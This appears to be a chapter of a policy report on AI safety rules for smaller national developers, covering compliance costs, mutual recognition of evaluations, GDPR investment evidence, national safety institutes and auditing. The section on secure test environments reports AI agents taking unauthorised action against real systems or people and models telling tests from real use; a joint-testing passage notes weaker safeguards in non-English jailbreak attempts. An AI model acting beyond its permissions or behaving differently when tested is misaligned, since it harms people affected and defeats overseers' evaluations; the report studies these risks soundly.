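A company in Toronto or Seoul will usually want to sell abroad, so its total compliance cost depends on how much of the work it must repeat for each country. Schwab and colleagues set out two views.

The researcher Joel Christoph argues that an AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change mostly the paperwork, with full documents for European customers and less complete ones elsewhere. By contrast, when the EU's data protection law took effect, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

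Iradukunda, a researcher at the ILINA Program, argues instead that the safety measures in the EU Code already apply to the model, and that signatories will follow the Code everywhere because customising a model for each market would cost too much.

Slaughter and May's experience with clients supports the second view for some duties. The firm says companies must build some compliance measures into the model, and that running a separate version for each region often takes too much computing power. For example, Anthropic announced a way to mark AI-generated text by slightly changing which words its model produces. The firm cites Anthropic as a company that has changed its products worldwide because of EU rules.

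I think each view is right about part of the cost. A small developer will build its safeguards once, to the strictest standard it faces, because it can't afford to run two models. But it will have to write documents, file reports and pay lawyers in every market. Slaughter and May add that a provider outside the EU may have to appoint a representative there. They also say small foreign providers face an open-ended risk, because the Act can apply even if only an AI system's output ends up in Europe.

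Reports written for one country are hard to reuse in another because countries define reportable events differently. California's law covers "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct counterpart in EU law, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite. Compute thresholds also differ, so a model can be subject to safety duties in the EU but not in South Korea. Where the guidance is vague, companies design separate procedures for each country, which are expensive to merge later.

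A company must repeat its evaluations in each market if regulators don't accept each other's results. For example, a developer with a €5 million project could have to run them five times to sell in five markets that all imposed the duties The Future Society priced.

| What the five regulators accept | Total bill | Share of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Only evaluations and documents made for them | €4.1 million | 82% |
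| One shared set of evaluations, with separate documents | €2.3 million | 45% |
| One shared set of both, with 10% more paperwork for each extra market | €1.0 million | 19% |

At the lower European estimate of €290,000 per market, about nine-tenths of the saving would come from sharing the evaluations. Repeated evaluation is still mostly a future problem, because only the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Now is a good time to agree on a common approach, before five countries have each written their own.

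### Accepting each other's tests

Under full mutual recognition, a regulator treats a foreign approval as if it were its own. Governments find this hard because it means trusting another country's judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes an easier arrangement in which regulators agree only on what an evaluation report must contain, such as the exact version of the model, the access testers had, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, the statistics and the dangers covered. An official in Tokyo could then read a report written for Brussels and decide whether it met Japan's standard. Japan might still reject the model, but the developer would not have to pay for the same test again.

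Parts of this exist already:

- Ten members, including the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, work on evaluation methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain, which coordinates it in 2026, promised to produce guidance on best practice this year.
- The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency.
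- MLCommons, an industry group, has released a common safety benchmark covering twelve types of hazard.
- The European Commission has published a template for reporting incidents with general-purpose models, and the OECD has proposed 29 criteria for such reports.

None of these yet lets a developer use one evaluation in two countries. Christoph wanted the EU's AI Office to publish a common format for evaluation reports before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. In September, Slaughter and May found that many of the issues most important to providers were still unclear. The European standards bodies aim to publish technical standards by late 2026, but these are mainly for high-risk products.

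Standards also cost money to adopt. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that a company needs six to twelve months to implement one, and the European bodies were considering about 35. A short common standard that replaced several national ones would help a small developer, but a long one added to them would hurt it.

Many governments also lack the legal means to act on a foreign test result. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven jurisdictions in their sample have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings. If Canada has no law setting out the consequences of a bad test result, it can't act on a European result either.

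Some governments may not want to recognise foreign tests. Christoph expects countries with their own AI industries to prefer domestic testing, even if it costs more, because it trains local evaluators. Some repetition can also improve safety. If two teams work independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one will find it. But five teams running the same benchmark will mostly miss the same flaws, so a second country would do better to accept the first set of results and spend its money on a test that nobody has run, such as one in its own language.

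## Do safety rules slow a domestic industry?

The cost of safety tests is a poor guide to how a rule affects investment, new companies and innovation. Two developers can pay the same amount for tests, and one can still lose an investor or decide not to build its next model while the other carries on as before. Economists have measured these effects for several older laws, but hardly at all for AI safety duties, which few companies have had to meet.

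### How rules could hold companies back, or help them

The companies that a rule deters are hard to count because many are never founded. Suppose some founders need €5 million to build a model and have a 12 per cent chance of earning €50 million from it. The expected return is €6 million, so investors can expect a profit of €1 million. The Future Society estimates that compliance costs €0.82 million for a small model. That would take most of the expected profit, and the investors might well put their money elsewhere. A company that expected ten times the profit would pay the compliance costs and go ahead.

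Unclear rules can deter investors even when the average cost is low. A start-up that could not survive a €2 million cost is better off with a rule that will certainly cost €1 million than with one that might cost nothing or €2 million. A slow regulator adds to the problem, because rivals cut their prices while a finished model waits for a decision.

Companies also threaten to relocate, but Mistral would still have to follow EU rules in Europe if it moved to San Francisco. According to an argument published in ProMarket, the University of Chicago's publication on competition policy, differing national rules work well when compliance is cheap and companies gain little from scale. But scale matters for general-purpose models, which cost a lot to train and little to copy, so their developers have more reason to lobby for matching rules across countries than to move.

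Rules can also help an industry. Buyers can't easily tell whether a model is safe, so passing a test they trust may win a developer customers at home and abroad. And a developer that finds a dangerous flaw before release avoids the lawsuits and bad publicity the flaw might have caused.

### Investment after Europe's data-protection law

The closest well-studied case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted it in 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue.

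Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019 to estimate the effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the United States, where the law had much less effect, from the change in the EU. EU ventures closed 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month than this comparison would predict. This doesn't necessarily mean that the number of EU deals fell. If American deals had grown by 40 per cent, a 26.1 per cent shortfall would still leave the EU with 103 deals for every 100 before the law.

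Young companies did worse than average. The shortfall was 30.3 per cent for ventures up to three years old and about 31 per cent for those that relied heavily on data, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release about the same research. The researchers suggest that unclear enforcement, which could differ between member states, put off some investors.

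Investors from farther away pulled back more:

| Investor's home | Fall in number of deals | Fall in money per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22% | 42% |
| Another EU country | 16% | 36% |
| The venture's own country | 12% | 28% |

The same three economists and a colleague later analysed 97,717 deals, and their findings weaken part of this result. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises the analysis for NBER, the American research organisation that published it. The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13 per cent, or about $1.6 billion a year. But the economists found no statistically significant fall among EU investors. The American pullback also eased over time, partly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led.

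Both analyses could overstate the damage. If an American fund skipped a deal in Berlin and made one in Boston instead, the gap between the EU and American deal counts grew by two, although the EU lost only one deal.

Effects on new products were larger. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022) summarises research on Google's app store, where the number of new apps fell by 47 per cent after GDPR took effect. The apps that disappeared had only about 3.3 per cent of the market between them, so users lost little. The fall in new apps mattered more, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, and the groups of apps launched after GDPR included 40 per cent fewer eventual successes. The store serves the whole world, so the researchers had no obvious unaffected market for comparison, and other changes to the store in 2018 may have contributed. However,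 a survey of 650 German developers supports a direct effect. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already built.

GDPR also helped the largest companies for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside suppliers of their technology, such as advertising tools. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. These changes had mostly faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

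### From phone apps to large models

Safety duties for large models should affect investment less than GDPR did. GDPR restricted the use of personal data, which thousands of ordinary companies relied on every day, whereas the EU's safety duties for models cover a handful of developers. A phone app may cost only a few thousand euros to build, so a modest legal bill can make it unviable, but a company that can rent $14 million of chips to reach the EU's threshold can usually find another million to comply.

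The finding about foreign investors applies better here, at least to companies that depend on American venture capital. But several national developers get their money from governments or from other businesses they own, so an American fund's doubts about Korean law would hardly affect Samsung, for example.

The same finding is relevant to the race to the bottom that supporters of a single standard fear. Jia and colleagues point out that countries that rely on foreign capital, including many middle powers, may lose the most if they adopt strict rules on their own.

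### French companies that stop at 49 employees

Duties that begin at a certain size can discourage companies from growing. French companies with 50 or more employees must, among other duties, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll. An unusually large number of French companies stay just below 50 employees.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, looked at whether these companies also innovate less. They found a sharp dip in the share of innovative companies just below the threshold. Other factors could explain the dip, so they also studied companies whose export markets had suddenly grown. Companies normally innovate more when this happens, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. They estimate that the duties act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation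 across the economy by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

The loss was limited to small improvements. A company that grows just past the threshold takes on all the duties for little extra business, so a company that does innovate has a reason to attempt something big.

Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016) estimate in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that the same French laws cost 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, and small companies gained. A size threshold can therefore protect the companies below it and still make the country poorer.

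Compute thresholds give developers a similar incentive to stay just below them. A developer that planned a training run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations could avoid the EU's safety duties, and a bill of around €1 million, by using 5 per cent less compute. The model would be almost as good, so the public would lose little innovation, but it would also lose a safety test. A developer that planned 2 × 10^25 operations would have to halve its training run to avoid the same duties, so it would have much less reason to do so.

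The French percentages don't carry over to AI developers. A French company that grows past the size threshold takes on ongoing duties for its whole workforce, while a developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on duties for one model. The Commission can also designate a model just below the compute threshold, which makes stopping there less attractive. Too few developers are near 10^25 FLOP for anyone to detect a dip like the French one statistically.

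### What South Korea and the EU show so far

South Korea's law has been in force since January 2026, but it doesn't yet provide evidence on whether safety duties slow the training of large models, because no Korean model comes near the threshold for those duties and the government has paused most enforcement. The duties for high-performance models are unlikely to have caused any fall in Korean AI investment, though the rules on labels and high-impact uses could have affected start-ups. Public money would be a more obvious explanation for any rise than the law.

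In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. S&P Global (2026) reports that private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025, 83.3 per cent more than in 2024. The number of deals fell from 438 to 392, so the average deal doubled from about $8.5 million to $17 million. One would expect fewer and larger deals if fixed compliance costs were driving out small companies, but also if AI companies needed more money for chips, and these totals can't distinguish between the two explanations. Most of 2025 had passed before the duties began, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

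Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties took effect. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion of that. Its chief executive had signed the July letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and he may have sincerely believed the rules were harmful, but they didn't stop his company from investing in a developer that had to follow them.

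Evidence on start-ups from before the duties began is mixed. In data on more than 55,000 companies up to 2023, the founding of AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the United States after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. But the original proposal had no duties for general-purpose models, and the period includes the launch of ChatGPT, which set off an American investment boom. In healthcare, most measures of AI device approvals, patents and venture funding showed no lasting change after the proposal.

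Surveys and open letters mainly record what people fear. Vestbee, a trade site for start-ups, describes a mid-2025 letter in which more than thirty founders and investors warned of a "fragmented, unpredictable regulatory environment". ActuIA reports on an earlier survey of 113 European start-ups and seven venture funds about the draft Act. Only 65 per cent of the start-ups had heard of the law beforehand, so about a third were predicting the effects of a law they had just learned about.

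In the clearest case of a withdrawal, Meta told users not to deploy some of its open-weight models in the EU. That may have deprived European companies of useful models, but it also removed a competitor to Mistral. Other delays have different legal causes. Apple held back its AI features in the EU in 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law with no AI safety duties.

### Chips, capital and energy

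Europe's shortage of capital is older than its AI rules. NBER's summary of the GDPR research reports that annual venture investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU over the past decade, against 0.7 per cent in the United States. American funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones since 2013, five years before GDPR took effect. The shortage matters a great deal in AI because the field accounted for nearly half of the world's venture funding, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025).

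Light rules don't make up for shortages of specialists and capital. Japan lagged in private AI investment while its government relied on voluntary guidelines. In Britain, which has no general AI law, 43 per cent of founders told the industry group Tech Nation that they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation pointed to shortages of specialists and of capital for growing companies. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) lists regulation alongside data, models, talent, energy, partnerships and finance, and concludes that none is enough by itself.

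The Future Society estimates that compliance costs for a training run of 10^26 operations are about 1 per cent of the chip rental. Waiving those costs entirely would not save a developer enough to buy the chips, or connect a data centre to the grid any sooner.

There is little sign that Europe has many strong developers training models with just under 10^25 operations, where only the lighter duties apply. It should have many if safety duties were the main obstacle.

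### Does cheaper computing buy more safety?

Governments that hesitate to impose safety rules often subsidise computing power instead, and some hope that developers with more computing power will also spend more on safety. Economists use the term "safety tax" for the speed or performance a developer gives up to make its system safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how this tax affects developers in a race.

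Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive a developer is, while α and β measure how quickly extra computing yields results. "Safety" means the odds of not causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. The most important number, θ, measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as it improves, so a high θ means a high safety tax.

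In the model, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize unless someone causes a disaster, in which case there is no prize and everyone bears a loss. The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing its spending while the others keep theirs the same.

With identical developers, cheaper computing makes the world safer only if θ is less than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that two developers, each with safety odds of four to one, double their computing for both purposes. Their odds then change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), which is greater than 1 only if θ is less than 1.

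| θ | Change in each developer's safety odds | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | Rises from 64% to 68% |
| 1 | No change | Stays at 64% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | Falls from 64% to 55% |

In the last row, the developers spend twice as much on safety, but their models are still more dangerous because they have become more capable faster than the safeguards have improved. Nobody knows the real value of θ. It is probably low for self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that is prone to crashing, and higher for a chatbot's knowledge of nerve agents, which most customers never notice.

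Subsidising one developer can also reduce safety. When θ is high, helping the weaker competitor narrows the gap between the two, which gives both more reason to neglect safety. In one of the paper's examples with a high θ, the safest policy is no subsidy. A very large subsidy to one developer does make the outcome safe, because its rivals can't keep up and it has room to be careful. But a middle power that provides some cheap chips to Mistral or Upstage is giving a weaker competitor a small subsidy.

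The model leaves out much that matters to these companies. In it, developers can't enter or leave the market, computing is the only input, and only one competitor wins, but Upstage can support itself by selling to Korean customers without beating OpenAI. Jensen and colleagues also tested their claims on many sets of numbers but didn't prove them in general.

The model doesn't include a safety rule, but its formulas can be used to estimate the effect of one. Suppose a government makes one of two equal developers move a tenth of the computing it uses for performance to safety. With β at 0.5, that developer's performance falls by 5 per cent and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 48.7 per cent. If both developers must do this, each still has a 50 per cent chance. Much of a domestic company's complaint about safety rules is therefore about rivals that don't have to follow them.

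Later models also give reason to doubt that more resources bring more safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies makes the race both faster and more dangerous, which is an argument against every country backing its own AI company. But adding a cautious, publicly funded company can improve the outcome in some circumstances.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) considers taking computing power for safety work from customer services instead of from research. In a scenario with very high assumed risks, a frontier laboratory's customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would otherwise have received during a period of rapid progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, and no new capabilities are delayed. A small developer would find this harder, because it needs the revenue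 from those customers to pay for its next model.

### The case that the drag is overstated

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments are giving up safety for a mostly imaginary gain in speed. He thinks well-designed rules often help companies innovate, because clear requirements let them plan. He also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap far less on digital regulation than on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

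His main examples come from other industries and from China:

| Example | Reported result | Why AI safety may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's financial "sandbox", where firms try out products under supervision | Authorisation 40% faster; 15% more funding for participants | Participants get a regulator's help, which an ordinary safety duty doesn't include |
| California's rule on zero-emission cars | Helped to create Tesla | Drivers want the electric car itself, but few customers want a nerve-agent filter |
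| American drug approvals | Median review time fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months | Even 9.9 months is very long in AI |
| China's registration of AI models | Most leading models cleared within weeks | Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months |

The drug example is probably the most useful, because it shows that a regulator with money and fixed deadlines can work much faster without dropping its tests. But at the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the price of a given AI ability falls by almost 90 per cent in 9.9 months, so a regulator of AI models would need to finish in weeks.

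Some of Abiri's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. Its finding that 57 per cent of those investors saw clear regulation as the main driver of growth is weak evidence of how safety tests would affect Mistral.

GDPR is the strongest evidence against Abiri's argument. It was a single law for the whole EU, and companies had two years to prepare, but American investors still reduced their investment. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks, many of which stopped offering some loans. He attributes this to bad design, but a small company can reply that legislators rarely intend to write a bad law, so it has to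 plan for the rules it is likely to get.

Abiri and his critics can both be right, because regulation can be a minor reason for a whole continent's lag and still be the reason one small company closes. The GDPR studies support the worry about small companies, particularly new ones with foreign investors, but give much less support to the claim that testing a few very large models would slow a national industry.

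### Safety as a selling point

*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argues that the AI Act would make Europe less dependent on American suppliers in the long run if the EU also reforms its capital markets. It warns that postponing the Act would weaken the "Brussels effect", in which companies elsewhere adopt EU rules as their own standard. If that effect holds, a European developer that already complies has a head start abroad. This is a forecast, however, and GDPR is not an encouraging precedent. Any increase in customers' trust in European companies wasn't enough to keep American investors from pulling back.

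A developer could recover the cost of safety compliance by attracting only a few more customers. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of €40 million spends €1 million on compliance and keeps half of each extra euro of sales as profit. It needs €2 million in new sales to break even, a 5 per cent increase. One contract with a large hospital group might bring in that much.

The hospital will pay for safeguards that protect it, such as those that reduce wrong answers and leaks of patient records. It has little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect strangers, such as the nerve-agent filter. A government can change that through what it buys. If Japan's civil service, for example, accepted only models with published tests for dangerous abilities, developers would have to pass those tests to reach 180,000 users.

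## Do smaller countries have the expertise, and can it be shared?

A government that buys only tested models needs people who can run the tests. The evaluations priced so far cost between about €100,000 and $2 million, which almost any government could afford. It is harder to hire someone who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, or to persuade a company to hand over a version of its model with the safeguards turned off.

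### What a serious evaluation takes

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a government's testers first decide who might try and which step usually stops them, such as growing enough of the virus. Virologists who have done similar work write practical questions about that step and a guide for scoring the answers. The testers then put the questions to a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

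If the model scores about as well as experts, the testers still don't know how much it would help a beginner. Finding out takes an experiment with novices, known as a human uplift study. Suppose 10 per cent of novices can complete a harmless laboratory task with only a search engine, and the testers want to detect a rise to 30 per cent with the model. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs this many people:

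n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59

So the study needs about 118 novices, a laboratory and supervisors. Schwab and colleagues found only two mentions of human uplift testing in the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, one in the EU's Code of Practice and the other in a document by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Tests for hacking and loss of control need different people and equipment.

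| | Biological weapons | Hacking | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Virologists and biosecurity analysts | Professional hackers | Researchers who study how models deceive |
| Place to test | A laboratory with harmless substitutes | Simulated company networks | Sealed-off computers where an agent can misbehave safely |
| Computing power | Little | A lot for long attacks | A lot for long, repeated runs |
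| Secret knowledge | Steps that real weapons programmes found hard | Unpublished software flaws | Usually none |
| Access to the model | A version that doesn't refuse | A version that doesn't refuse | Its reasoning and details of its training |

The cost of computing is rarely the main obstacle. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's July 2026 warning that cheap hacking tests can understate a model's ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". But even if each of the 59 network attacks needed to clear a model cost ten times AISI's earlier figure of $85, the total would be about $50,000, less than a specialist's yearly salary.

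Secure test environments are harder to get right. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. AISI is probably the best-staffed public institute in the world, so a start-up that tests an agent on its office network could also cause the kind of accident its tests are meant to prevent. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues warn could let dangerous abilities go undetected. A tester who sees only a model's answers is unlikely to notice this.

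People with secret knowledge are the hardest experts to hire. Britain's AI Security Institute says its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and its other leaders include people who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A country without a large intelligence service or a leading laboratory has few such people to recruit.

Getting access to foreign models is a serious problem for testers, but access to domestic ones is a much smaller problem. Cohere has good reasons to cooperate with the Canadian government, which plans to invest in it. Testers don't need permission to test open-weight models, which is how the British and American institutes were able to test Kimi K3. Testers could do the same with the models from South Korea's national competition. So people are usually the scarcest resource for testing domestic models.

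Smaller developers have some expertise. Cohere, Domyn, G42, LG AI Research and Naver were among the industry reviewers of the International AI Safety Report. But staff need to be much more specialised to run a biological evaluation than to review a report.

### Six national institutes

The next table compares the public institutes of six countries. The information on legal powers comes from Schwab and colleagues. "Unclear" means no reliable figure is readily available.

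| Country | Money | Staff | Power over developers | Public test of a domestic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Extra £120 million (October 2026) | About 200 (March 2026) | None; companies choose to submit models | None known, but over 30 leading models tested by March 2026 |
| South Korea | Unclear | About 30 planned (2024) | None; the science ministry enforces the law | A Kakao model (December 2025) |
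| Japan | Unclear | About 30 (March 2026) | None | None known |
| Singapore | S$50 million for its host research centre (2022) | Unclear | None | SEA-LION, for cultural bias only (2024) |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Unclear | None | None known |
| India | About 200 million rupees ($2.5 million) for all safety work in the IndiaAI Mission (2024) | Unclear | None | None known |

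Britain is far ahead of the other five. The extra £120 million announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is alone roughly four times the Canadian institute's five-year budget. Canada plans to put more than thirty times that budget into Cohere. India set aside over 200 times as much for computing power as for safety work.

The record of the British institute, AISI, gives a rough idea of what a smaller one could do. AISI has over 100 technical staff, according to the British science and technology ministry (DSIT, 2026). It tested a little over 30 models in roughly its first two and a half years, or about one a month. At the same rate per person, an institute with ten testers would test one every ten months. A small institute could probably do better than this, because AISI also does a lot of research. But South Korea's national competition alone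 produced four large models in one round.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has struggled to grow. In December 2025 the government planned to "immediately" double its staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) shows that it still had about 30 people at the end of March, some of them part-time. The institute blames a worldwide shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay. Having to coordinate twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations also slows it down.

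Japan's prime minister has since indicated that the institute should grow to about 200 people, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. That would make it more than three times the size of its American counterpart, which has about 60 people according to the Japanese institute. A government can change its pay rules within about a year, but training a virologist takes much longer.

Legal powers would help an institute act on what it finds, but they would not solve the staffing problem. Schwab and colleagues point out that Britain's institute has no statutory mandate and can't compel a company to change a model. Japan uses public purchasing as a partial substitute for such powers. Its 2026 guideline requires companies that supply the government with generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major update, which gives officials some influence over Sakana AI if it wants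 government customers.

### Safety as a public good

Governments could address the shortage by supplying safety expertise as a public good, meaning that one country's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily exclude them. A method for testing models fits this description well. Suppose a biological test costs $3 million to design and $100,000 to run on one model. If ten countries each designed their own test and ran it on one model, they would pay $31 million in total. Sharing one design would reduce the total to $4 million.

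Each country would still prefer another country to pay the $3 million. This is less of a problem if one country has its own reasons to pay. Britain does, because it wants to understand the foreign models its citizens use.

Other parts of an evaluation are harder to share. A virologist who is testing a Korean model can't test a Canadian one at the same time. Governments can share their most sensitive questions about pathogens only with institutes that can keep them secret, because an attacker could learn from published questions and a developer could train a model to do well on them.

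On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. He also offered AI companies help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The offer doesn't specify a price, a waiting time or whether small companies qualify. AISI tests about one model a month, so it could quickly run out of testers if Mistral, Cohere, LG and others all accepted.

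For smaller national developers, this offer is more dependable than British tests of American models. In September 2026, the White House ordered Anthropic to stop sharing its models with AISI, but it has no similar authority over a Korean company's model.

### What the joint tests found

The institutes already work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Japanese institute lists five meetings between November 2024 and February 2026. In a joint test, members agree on tasks and scoring, divide up the work, run the same models and compare their results.

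The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in late 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1. It covered academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The institutes mainly wanted to test whether different teams could get comparable results, and they found that small differences in method could change a model's score.

In the second exercise, members translated harmful requests on topics such as privacy and violent crime into ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. They then gave the requests to Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to get around them. The testers also had a language model grade the answers, but it disagreed with human graders often enough that people still had to check its grades.

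The third exercise covered AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. One group tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud in several languages, and another tested hacking. The hacking group found that settings such as the number of attempts could change the result. It also had to read the agents' logs to find out whether a failure was caused by the model or the test. The institutes published the reports on the second and third exercises in mid-2025.

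These results matter to smaller national developers because many of them sell models for languages that American companies serve less well. British testers can build a simulated network for a Korean model to attack, but they need Korean speakers to judge whether the model gives dangerous advice in Korean. An institute with 30 people could therefore specialise in its country's languages and rely on Britain to test for biology and hacking risks.

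The exercises have not yet certified any model as safe, and the joint language tests didn't measure how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. The network's February 2026 document on evaluation records agreement on fairly basic principles, for example that an evaluation needs a clear purpose.

### Tools a small developer can use today

Several governments give away testing software:

- **Inspect**, from AISI, runs a model through a set of tasks and scores the results. Developers can write their own tasks or use ones that others have published, including hacking tasks.
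- **Japan's evaluation environment**, released in September 2025, comes with datasets and source code that companies can adapt. The Japanese institute built it because companies struggled to turn its written guides into actual tests. About ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements.
- **AI Verify**, from Singapore, includes tests for specific technical attacks. In 2026 Singapore added a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

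With perhaps one engineer, a small company could use this free software to find ordinary failures, such as leaked personal data or weak safeguards in Japanese. It could also get an early warning about its model's hacking ability. It would still need outside experts for the biological test, because the software can't supply the secret questions or evaluate an unfamiliar answer.

### Could a small company afford an auditor?

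An evaluation tests a model, while an audit also checks the company that developed it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors to verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. Auditors would examine how a company protects its model's weights, how it uses AI internally and how its managers decide whether a model is safe to release. They could inspect training records, interview staff and, if necessary, examine the model's internal workings.

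Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely fairly heavily on information from the company. At level 2, auditors get more confidential information and examine the whole company more closely. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technology or organisation to reach levels 3 and 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced.

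They define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best, so a national developer ten months behind should have an audit but one eighteen months behind need not. Whether a company should have an audit could therefore change with each release.

Such an audit has no established price, but the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed for outside experts gives a rough estimate. Suppose a level 1 audit takes four people 30 working days each, and a level 2 audit takes six people 60 days each.

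| Company | Level 1: $360,000 | Level 2: $1.08 million |
|---|---|---|
| Project budget of $5 million | 7% | 22% |
| Annual revenue of $40 million | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Annual revenue of $20 billion | 0.002% | 0.005% |

A company the size of Upstage or Cohere could probably pay for level 1, but the cost would be a heavy burden on a $5 million project. Auditing a small company might take fewer days because it has fewer staff and systems to examine. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep monitoring a company between full audits, because a small update can make an old conclusion wrong.

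Finding auditors may be harder than paying them. The paper's contributors work mostly for American and British organisations, with a few exceptions such as SaferAI in France and Mila in Canada. This is only weak evidence of where auditors live, but it is consistent with the institutes' trouble hiring. If auditing quickly becomes compulsory, large laboratories could outbid everyone else for the few auditors available.

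Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose rules on disclosing financial ties, waiting periods before auditors take jobs at companies they have audited, and a public body to supervise auditors. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company. A government could pool fees from all developers and assign the auditors, which would help small companies if fees rose with revenue.

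Independence also depends on who controls publication. In a British parliamentary hearing, Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Companies have legitimate secrets, but readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a bad result. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

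### A multinational developer

Countries could pool their experts more completely by building a model together. The multinational blueprint of November 2025 asks mid-sized economies to combine their computing infrastructure, data and skilled people. Yoshua Bengio of Mila wrote it with researchers at European universities and institutes, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). They warn that countries without their own advanced models or the chips to train them will have to choose "between dependence and weakness".

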